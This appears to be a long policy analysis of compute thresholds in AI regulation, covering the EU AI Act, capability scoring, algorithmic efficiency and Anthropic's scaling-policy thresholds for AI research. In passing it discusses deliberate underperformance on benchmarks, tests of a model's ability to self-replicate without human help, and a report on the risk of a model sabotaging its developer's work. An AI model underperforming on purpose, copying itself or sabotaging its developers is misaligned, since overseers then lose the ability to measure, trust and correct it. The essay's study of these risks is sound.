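The Commission's 2021 proposal for the act focused on uses of AI, such as hiring or medical devices. After the success of ChatGPT, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to put duties on the developers of general-purpose models as well. France, Germany and Italy opposed this, and in November they circulated a paper proposing that developers follow codes of conduct instead, at first without sanctions. On 8 December, after about 36 hours of talks, Parliament and the member states agreed that all general-purpose models would have light duties, mainly about transparency and copyright, and that those above 10^25 operations would have heavier ones.

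Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that investigates business lobbying, attributes much of this outcome to two start-ups. Mistral, a French developer founded in April 2023, had 22 employees but was well connected. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had called for more regulation when he was France's minister for digital affairs, but later helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the act would damage Europe's competitiveness. Mistral's representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department about two months after the company was founded, and dined with President Macron at the Élysée Palace. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Its lobbying papers argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves, and the German government adopted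 this position.

The companies presented their position as a matter of principle and European independence. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued publicly in November 2023 that a model is like a programming language, which nobody regulates just because people can write malware in it. Both companies warned that strict rules would stop Europe from building its own AI industry. They were content with the final act. Mensch told *Le Monde* that it was "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, said late changes had brought "significant improvements".

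Very few models were above the threshold at the time. Corporate Europe Observatory counted only GPT-4. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, the law professor Hacker (2023) listed GPT-4 and possibly Google's Gemini and one or two others. He thought the threshold was too high and wanted 10^24, which would also have covered GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, all already on the market. He cited an estimate that compliance would add only about 1 per cent to the development cost of such models, which he thought companies like Mistral could afford.

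In its published questions and answers on the deal, the Commission said the threshold would cover GPT-4 and probably Gemini, so officials had compared it with existing models. That comparison does not show why they chose 10^25 over a nearby figure. Recital 111 explains the choice of compute as a measure but gives no reason for the number.

The claim that negotiators chose 10^25 to keep Mistral out is an inference from documented facts, namely the governments' opposition, the meetings, Aleph Alpha's papers and the companies' satisfaction. Corporate Europe Observatory does not report that either company asked for that number, and Aleph Alpha, at least, had wanted no rules for models at all. Negotiators who only meant to cover the most advanced models, as the act's definition requires, would probably also have set the threshold just below GPT-4's estimated total. Dated drafts with other figures,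 or a lobbying paper that proposed one, would help decide between these explanations.

The lobbying probably had more effect on the duties below the threshold. Parliament had wanted binding obligations, such as checks on fundamental rights, to apply to general-purpose models much more widely. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the final deal removed most of these. The 10^25 threshold mattered so much to small developers because models below it had few remaining obligations.

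The group also questions whose interests Mistral was serving. In February 2024, two months after the deal, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. People involved in the negotiations had noticed American companies lobbying less towards the end, and Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to investigate whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. The timing suggests that the two companies may have coordinated, but does not prove it.

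### Pressure to raise the threshold

By mid-2025, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, supported revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut the presumption, though Bertuzzi does not report whether Bengio wanted the threshold higher or lower. The Commission planned to brief governments on the matter that September.

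Some companies wanted the option of a test based on capabilities. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, proposed this option while accepting compute "for now" as an imperfect proxy. It acknowledged that benchmarks offer little legal certainty because they saturate quickly and lack standard methods.

The main argument for a higher threshold is that the regulator has limited capacity. Outside experts who advised the Commission on compute recommended 10^26 because they expected the existing threshold to cover too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. They wanted officials to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A threshold of 10^26 would no longer cover Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

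Better algorithms, however, are a reason to lower the threshold, in Europe as in America. The disagreement is partly about the rule's purpose. The threshold should rise with the size of the leading models' training runs if the rule is meant to follow those models, but fall if it is meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability and that ability comes to require less computation. The act's definition of high-impact capabilities favours following the leading models, but a dangerous model remains dangerous after a better one appears.

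Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to an update in April 2026, even though observers expected dozens of models to pass the threshold within months. The consolidated text of Article 51 was unchanged in November 2026, so the threshold is still 10^25 operations. The Commission also does not appear to have announced designating any model based on its capabilities, although the lack of an announcement is weaker evidence than the text of a statute.

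The 10^25 threshold matters more now that the Commission can enforce the rules. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but for the first year officials could not impose fines. Since 2 August 2026 they have been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

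### Scoring capability directly

In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's scientific service, announced a collection of six studies by outside experts on how to classify models. The studies show what a replacement for the compute threshold might look like, though they do not represent the Commission's position.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combine several benchmarks into one score. To demonstrate this, they tested 33 models on four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro contains exam questions with ten answer choices, GPQA-diamond science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour, MATH level 5 hard mathematics problems, and HumanEval short programming tasks.

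They first put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each one's average score and dividing by a measure of how widely the scores spread. They then applied principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the four results on which the models differ most. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the authors interpret this sum as general capability. It accounted for 69 per cent of the variation among the models. Let P, G, M and H stand for a model's ordinary results, between 0 and 1, on the four benchmarks in the order given above. The formula is then:

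score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

The formula ranks models but does not determine which of them count as highly capable. For that, the regulator picks a reference model at the edge of the group it wants to cover, and that model's score becomes the cut-off. The authors used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustration:

(2.60 × 0.735) + (3.27 × 0.439) + (2.30 × 0.476) + (1.98 × 0.902) − 5.25 = 0.98

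With unrounded weights the result is 0.993. Four of the models compare as follows:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Score | Reaches the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.763 | 0.551 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 1.827 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.993 | Yes (reference) |
| Mistral Large | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.942 | No |
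| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.732 | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.829 | 0.523 | No |

Llama 3.1 is well above the compute threshold but falls far short of this cut-off. Mistral Large misses it by 0.051. Four more correct answers among the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond would have put it over, which is a small margin on which to base legal duties. The paper recommends averaging three runs on most of the benchmarks, which would reduce the role of luck but not remove it.

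The choice of reference model has an even larger effect. Nine of the 33 models reach the cut-off set by GPT-4o. If the regulator had picked OpenAI's o1-preview, which scores 2.792, only two would. In the paper, this choice is left to the regulator, with the note that by July 2025 a stronger model would have been a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. Officials can use the statistics to rank models consistently, but how many companies to regulate remains a political decision.

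Hobbhahn and colleagues call their data a proof of concept, and it has obvious faults. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it kept reaching its token limit before answering. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scored 73 per cent on the hard mathematics problems, against 48 per cent for GPT-4o. The Llama score is almost certainly an error, or one of the few missing results that they filled in statistically. The ranking was fairly stable when they left out any one benchmark, but a developer facing a fine would reasonably want better measurements.

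The proposal is to save money by testing in stages. A model scoring below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests, and the expensive tests of whether a model can work as a software engineer would come last. The proposal also includes replacing saturated benchmarks and updating the cut-off every six months. Frequent updates are unavoidable because models have improved so much that these four benchmarks probably no longer distinguish the best models from one another. But each update changes the rule, so a developer planning a model that will take a year to build could not know which tests it would face. A compute threshold largely avoids this uncertainty.

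A developer might also score badly on purpose to avoid the heavier duties. The proposal would forbid training on the test questions, and if the regulator got a better result with the same methods, that result would prevail. Another expected deterrent is that low scores would put off customers. This seems weak, because a developer could submit a poor score under the official procedure while advertising a better one obtained with more elaborate methods.

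### Safety tests and reach

A general capability score may miss a model that is unremarkable overall but unusually willing or able to help with an attack. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) therefore proposes a second trigger based on safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful behaviour. They might measure whether a model gives useful answers to questions about weapons, or how well it carries out a cyberattack.

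Because such tests are expensive, Vanschoren would begin with a cheap screening of every model for general capability, manipulation and signs that people might lose control of it. Only models that raised concerns, or that were meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would take the full tests on weapons and cyberattacks. This saves money but undermines the proposal's main purpose, because a mediocre model that was unusually strong in biology could pass the screening and never take the biology test. He also acknowledges that safety benchmarks are immature, with limited coverage and few common standards.

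Reach, the number of people who use a model, is a proxy for a different kind of harm. A chatbot that slants its answers about politics does little damage if a thousand people use it, but it could affect an election if fifty million do, even if it is far from the most capable model. Annex XIII already lets the Commission consider reach. The proposal in the Joint Research Centre's collection would have every company that offers a model to many people report each month how many people used it more than a few times. Officials would add up the figures for each model and look closely at models with millions of users in the EU.

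Companies already collect most of these numbers, although some users would be counted twice. One customer who connects a model to an app may represent a million people, so the app's operator would have to report too. Download counts and social media mentions are public, but they are poor substitutes because they do not show how many people use a model, or where.

A company cannot know a model's reach until after release, so a trigger based on reach gives no early warning. Only some of the heavier duties would suit models included for their reach. Protecting a model from theft and testing whether it can help build weapons would do nothing about political bias, though the general duty to assess and reduce risks could cover it. Developers of popular but less capable models would therefore have to do a good deal of work unrelated to the reason their models were included.

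## Models that a compute line puts on the wrong side

The American and European thresholds both assume that a model trained with more compute is usually more capable, which is roughly true among models of about the same age. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* provides some of the evidence. It lists large models, including many whose developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch estimated the missing figures using the relationship between compute and benchmark scores in models whose compute is known. To test the method, it hid each known figure in turn and estimated it from the model's scores alone. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

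That is small compared with the tenfold gap between the two thresholds, but it matters for a model close to either one. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold, but it scored like a model trained with about 1.5 × 10^25, nearly twice as many. Epoch also had to leave out models less efficient than Meta's Llama 3 family, because older models got much less from the same number of operations. Over several years, or between developers with very different methods, the relationship between compute and scores is much looser.

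### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, the "active" ones, to process any given token. The rule of thumb counts only these, because the rest do no arithmetic on that token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the total is:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one. Llama 3.1 405B used more than eleven times as much compute, yet DeepSeek-V3 easily beat it in the four-benchmark comparison by Hobbhahn and colleagues. DeepSeek-V3 also scored higher than GPT-4o, for which Epoch gives the same compute total as for Llama. But Epoch inferred GPT-4o's total from its benchmark scores, so it is weak evidence about how compute relates to scores. The comparison with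 Llama is much firmer because Meta published the figures for that model.

The European Commission could still designate such a model individually, but California has no equivalent power under SB 53.

### GPT-5 and the models of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Bengio and colleagues note that GPT-5 did better on a range of benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. It also very likely took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-4.5 may have been disappointing for its size. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

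Outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-4.5 exceeded the American threshold. Epoch lists its training compute as 6.4 × 10^25 but marks the figure as low-precision. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect describing the project as "aiming for another 10x jump", and ten times GPT-4's estimated compute would be about 2 × 10^26. Epoch also supposes, in its essay on GPT-5, that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less to train than xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26. Epoch's listed figure is therefore probably too low. OpenAI presumably knows the true figure and could report it to a regulator.

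According to Epoch, most of the best-performing models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. That is at most about 6 × 10^25 operations, so most of the leading models of that period, like GPT-5, would have fallen below the American threshold.

The comparison is harder to make for 2026. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, but it does not give training compute for either model. Even exact compute totals would rank the two models wrongly on one skill, whichever model took more compute, because Astra leads in mathematics and Fable leads in software engineering (167 points to 164).

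### Why capability and compute come apart

Better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does far better on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. Researchers estimate that the compute needed fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a reduction of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, including training after the initial phase. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also gives a median of about tenfold a year, but its authors call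 the method quite unreliable because they had so little data.

The differences matter a great deal for a fixed threshold. Suppose reaching a capability takes 10^26 operations today. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, it would drop to 10^25 in about two years. A tenfold annual fall would take one year, and a sixtyfold fall seven months.

Small developers may benefit less than these rates imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which the compute savings of a newer design, the Transformer, over an older one grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If most progress is of this kind, a developer needs a lot of compute to benefit from it, which would make compute thresholds more reliable. But this conclusion is extrapolated from experiments that used at most about 10^18 operations, a hundred-millionth of the American threshold.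 *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if the savings do reach small developers, dangerous models could eventually be trainable on computers that nobody monitors, and regulating by compute would stop working at any threshold.

Distillation lets a developer reuse the results of someone else's large training run. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the performance of a language model called BERT for about 3 per cent of its training compute. At the same ratio, a model distilled from one that took 10^26 operations would need only 3 × 10^24. BERT was tiny by present standards, so the ratio may not carry over. But because the EU's count leaves out the teacher model's training, a distilled model could fall below the threshold despite performing nearly as well as a teacher above it. Distillation does require a capable teacher, so some developer must usually have crossed the threshold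 first.

Since about September 2024, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, has changed how much compute a given level of performance requires. Developers had typically used a hundred times as much compute on pretraining, the initial phase of learning from text, as on everything after it. Epoch estimates that the new methods let them cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance, though the estimate rests on limited data and varies by benchmark. Suppose a model would have needed 2 × 10^26 operations of pretraining and 2 × 10^24 afterwards. If pretraining falls to 2 × 10^25 and the rest stays the same, the total drops from 2.02 × 10^26 to 2.2 × 10^25, which moves the model from above the American threshold to well below it.

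The saving is also partly temporary. By one estimate that Epoch cites, developers could increase the compute for this later training tenfold every four months. If it started at 1 per cent of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months, and further increases would then raise the total substantially. Epoch expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5 for this reason. Such growth also undermines the recommendation in *Training Compute Thresholds* to count only pretraining, which was based on later training usually adding only about 1 per cent.

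The last source of error arises after training. A reasoning model can work at length on a question before answering, so its performance depends on how much computation its user pays for. Cost limits this less than it used to. Early in 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model reached 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well at $0.0004 a question. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a September summary for Epoch, find that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen 13-fold a year.

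That rate describes the price of running models and cannot be applied to training compute. Some of the fall may come from companies charging a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up, since the decline is fastest at first (75-fold a year) and slows to about fivefold after two years. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a fall of fivefold to tenfold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that token prices, adjusted for quality, fall by only about half each year, and that the price of a completed task has stopped falling because reasoning models use so many more tokens. Buyers who keep choosing models that think for longer can pay as much as before, even as the price of reaching a fixed score falls. That price matters more to a regulator, because it shows how soon someone with little money can afford a particular dangerous ability.

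### A first filter or a final test

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that a compute threshold will misclassify some models. They defend compute only as an easy first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. This filter has to be applied too early to rely on capability tests or user numbers. Developers know a run's compute in advance, outsiders can check it, and reducing it usually makes the model less capable. Runs that use more compute also cost more, so most small developers stay below the threshold.

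In their scheme, crossing the threshold gives the regulator information and obliges the developer to study the model's risks. The law could also require precautionary safeguards, as long as the developer can remove them if they prove unnecessary. The safeguards a model ultimately needs should depend on what it can do.

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the Canadian AI developer Cohere, makes the opposing case. It draws on the essay by Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab. It objects, among other things, that a model's danger depends on its training data, its safety training and the setting in which people use it, none of which compute measures. This is a decisive objection to using compute as a final test, but not to using it as a first filter. The closer look that follows is meant to examine exactly these things, and the developer of a harmless model above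 the threshold only has to do an unnecessary assessment. This defence assumes that the developer can then be released from the heavier duties. The EU lets developers argue for this, but SB 53 doesn't, though its duties are lighter.

Cohere also complains that nobody has settled how to count operations. The uncertainty matters little for either purpose, except close to the threshold. The compute of the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year, so an error of 30 per cent equals about ten weeks of growth.

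The paper's most serious objection is that small models can outperform large ones. One of its examples is Llama 3 8B, which beats Falcon 180B despite having less than a twentieth as many parameters. Llama learned from far more text, so the difference in training compute is only about fivefold, and both models are below both thresholds. The general point still holds, and it is a particular problem for a filter, because nobody will look more closely at a dangerous model that the filter misses.

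Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves gradually, so regulators have time to lower the threshold or add other tests. This is a fair answer when a small model catches up with a larger one. For example, officials could have studied GPT-4o's abilities before DeepSeek-V3 appeared with similar ones. But the extra time does not help when a new ability first appears in a model below the threshold. That could easily have happened with a threshold of 10^26 operations while most leading models were below it. It is much less likely at 10^25, because nearly all of those models were above that level. (Cohere's paper says that probably no existing model met either threshold, but GPT-4 had passed the European threshold of 10^25 in 2023.) The lower threshold is therefore the better filter, as long as the regulator can handle the number of models above it.

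### How many models will cross

That number is growing quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast it in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They first projected the world's total compute for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 30 to 40 per cent of that compute to training models for release, then divided this share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 operations (90 per cent range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148).

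Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These are not forecasts of how many models the law will cover, since some will be available only in China and some will generate video, which may not count as general-purpose. The projections may also well be too low, because the data cover only models notable enough for Epoch's database and modified versions of existing models are left out. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model built on it, count as one model.

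Kumar and Manning's forecast started from about 30 public models above the European threshold and two above the American one in April 2025. Epoch's list of named models from mid-2025 has 33 above 10^25 and 22 more that might be. Epoch rates its estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33. The list fits the forecast's starting point but is too early to test the forecast.

Public records may no longer be good enough to test a compute line. In September 2026 Epoch AI's website still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. It also reported that the compute of leading language models was growing about fivefold a year, which would imply a run of around 2.5 × 10^27 operations by mid-2026. Some developer has probably done a run that large without disclosing its size. The European Commission should have a better count, since developers have to notify it of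 runs that large.

### A threshold that moves with the frontier

Cohere suggested thresholds that change over time. Kumar and Manning examined one such rule, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 6 to 35. That is close to the 10 to 20 models the Commission's outside advisers wanted officials to focus on. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number, and legislators wouldn't have to keep amending the law.

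But one company's training run would then determine whether the rule covers everybody else's models. When xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, the threshold would have risen to 4.6 × 10^25. By Epoch's estimates, several leading models would have been treated as follows:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? | Within a factor of ten of Grok-3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No | No |
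| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25, probably more | Yes | Uncertain | Yes |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in the same month as Grok-3, was among the most capable models available. The moving threshold would probably have excluded it because a competitor had used more compute. It would also exclude DeepSeek-V3, as both fixed thresholds do. Developers would also need to know how much compute the largest training run used, which a rival may be keeping secret, so the regulator would have to publish a figure.

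Brundage and colleagues instead define the frontier by performance, as models no more than a year behind the best. This definition would have included DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 however much compute they used. It would also include Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best model with publicly downloadable weights in October 2026, which was six to seven months behind the leaders in cyber ability, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The drawback, as with any capability test, is that the measurement comes late.

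Any threshold that rises with the frontier also eventually stops covering models that are still as dangerous as before. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that open models small enough for a personal computer trail the frontier by a year or less. Under a one-year definition, the rules could therefore stop covering a dangerous ability at about the time that anyone with a good home computer could run a model that has it.

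## Anthropic's threshold for AI that does AI research

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at first gave compute a smaller role than lawmakers have. In its 2023 safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, compute determined when the company had to test a model, and the test results determined which safeguards the model needed. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since. Its threshold for AI that can do AI research began with a list of tasks for a model to attempt, and now depends mainly on a judgement about how fast the company's models are improving. In November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met this threshold.

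The threshold addresses a feedback loop in which a model that could do researchers' work would help build a better model, which would do the work even faster. Capabilities might then improve faster than anyone could test them, and other dangers from AI would arrive sooner.

### Tests timed by effective compute

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method needs half as many operations to get the same result, a training run that uses it with twice as many operations as the last run increases effective compute fourfold. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to repeat its full set of tests after a fourfold increase, or after three months of improvements to a model it had already trained.

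This schedule accounts for algorithmic progress, but outsiders can't check it because only the developer can compare its new methods with its old ones.

One set of tests measured whether a model could survive and copy itself without human help. The tasks represented work that takes an expert 2 to 8 hours, and a model that completed half of them crossed the threshold. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy such a model without a stricter set of safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

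The policy set other numerical requirements to guard against falsely reassuring results. Testers had to use 1 per cent of compute for elicitation. The tests also had to give warning early enough that a model's effective compute could still grow sixfold before the model became dangerous. Since the next tests were due after a fourfold increase, this left a 1.5-fold margin for error. The company's board approved the tests in advance.

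### The lapses of 2024

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed four ways it had not fully complied with its policy. Its most recent tests were three days late. Its testers had replaced the listed autonomy tasks with others they thought were better, without first changing the policy. Some tests did not use basic elicitation methods, such as taking the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

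Anthropic judged that all four issues posed minimal risk. A three-day delay is trivial, but weak elicitation is more serious because a low score allowed the company to continue without stricter safeguards. The missing buffer was a problem with the rule itself, since Anthropic admitted that its methods could not predict such a margin with any confidence.

Anthropic then loosened the rules in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the revision extended the three-month interval to six months and dropped the fixed figures for elicitation and the buffer. Anthropic no longer had to run tests chosen in advance, but it had to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds. It explained that the short interval had led to hurried testing, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These reasons are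 sensible, but outsiders could no longer point to a number and show that the company had missed it, as Anthropic itself had just done.

The same revision turned the autonomy threshold into a "checkpoint". If a model could do a wide range of 2-to-8-hour software tasks, Anthropic would now run further tests and prepare safeguards faster, but would not have to apply them, because it had decided that this level of ability did not require ASL-3. The revision also added Anthropic's first threshold for AI research.

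### Two levels, and a survey of staff

In March 2025 Anthropic split the new threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It would reach the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute, which meant two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate in one year. Anthropic estimated that rate at about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress was roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35).

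If a model reached the lower level, Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic would have to stop if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without such safeguards.

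In February 2026, Anthropic ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4. By then, the company's automated tests were mostly saturated. According to the model's system card, the developer's published report on a new model's abilities and risks, the ruling rested mainly on an internal survey. None of the 16 employees who answered thought that better tools could make the model able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

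Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold had come to require "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, although it had not found that the model crossed the threshold.

People who use a model every day may well know its weaknesses better than a benchmark can show. But only sixteen people answered, and all of them worked for Anthropic, which would have been worse off had they answered differently. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its wider claim that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low.

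### Version 3 and the dropped pause

Two weeks after the ruling on Opus 4.6, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.0 kept only one threshold for AI research, based on the old upper level. The ability to replace an entry-level researcher, which Anthropic was finding hard to rule out, would no longer trigger any requirements by itself. Anthropic also removed the duty to write an affirmative case.

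The promise to hold back models that lacked adequate safeguards also changed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe how the new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic had committed to security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model, but now only recommends it.

Anthropic's main reason for rewriting the policy is that the danger depends on what every leading developer does. If Anthropic paused while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models. Another reason is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that no one could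 yet achieve the strongest level of security in the standard scheme.

Williams and Freund, who at first reacted badly to the change, list several objections. Breaking a promise to pause attracts scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, but publishing a report that admits high risk probably won't. Other developers modelled their policies on Anthropic's and may treat the change as permission to weaken their own. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides which parts of its reports to redact. And if it believes that only collective action can work, it should be pressing harder for regulation.

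The promise had always contained an exception, but Anthropic had let some people think it was firm, and they felt misled. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund eventually concluded that openly dropping the promise was better than keeping one the company would not follow.

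Later events give some support to the argument about incentives. Nine months after rewriting its policy, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI research. Under the old policy, that declaration would have obliged the company to do much more.

### What doubling the rate of progress means

Version 3.0 described the threshold as compressing two years of AI progress into one. This could mean either that models improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Version 3.1, in April 2026, defined the threshold by the speed of improvement. On its website, Anthropic called this a clarification that did not significantly change the policy, though the changelog refers to "some substantive changes".

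The July revision, version 3.4, was still the latest one on Anthropic's policy page on 2 December 2026. Anthropic can meet its threshold in either of two ways:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at up to five times the cost.
- The company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and it is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of this. It must also seem likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

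The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the decision. They then report it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors.

The policy gives an example of doubling. In a normal year, a company might use three times as much training compute and also make its algorithms three times as efficient:

3 × 3 = 9-fold growth in effective compute

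Twice the rate of progress means two such years in one:

9 × 9 = 81-fold growth

Growth of 18-fold would fall far short, because each year's gains multiply those of the year before.

Making researchers twice as productive would have a much smaller effect. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why, and the policy's numbers can illustrate the argument. If AI speeds up research on algorithms but training compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to provide the remaining 27-fold gain. Algorithmic progress normally provides a threefold gain each year, so this would require three years of progress in one.

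Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and experimental computing matter equally, as Cotra assumes for simplicity, the speed of algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of researchers' productivity. To triple the speed, AI would have to make researchers nine times as productive. Doubling their productivity would make algorithmic progress about 1.4 times as fast. In the policy's example, effective compute would then grow about 14-fold in the year, compared with the normal 9-fold and the 81-fold that the threshold requires.

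Cotra's own estimate is a four- to ninefold rise in productivity at first, and perhaps a tenfold rise after some months, because researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner.

In version 3.4 Anthropic made the threshold harder to reach. Under the April wording, the company had to compare its progress with what it would expect without significant help from AI. Now progress must also be twice as fast as the best pace Anthropic sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. Suppose progress would have slowed to 3-fold a year without AI, but AI keeps it at the earlier 9-fold. A 9-fold gain is two successive 3-fold gains, so AI has doubled the rate of progress. This might have crossed the threshold under the April wording, but it does not under the July wording, because progress is no faster than before.

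Anthropic reasons that the threshold should identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and that progress at a steady pace may simply stay steady. This fits the original worry about feedback. But a company that gets half its progress from AI already depends heavily on AI's work, even if its overall progress isn't speeding up, and a steady pace doesn't show this dependence.

### A ruling close to the threshold

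The new wording took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the date covered by Anthropic's next assessment. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2" (quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, though it thought AI had been a key factor in sustaining it.

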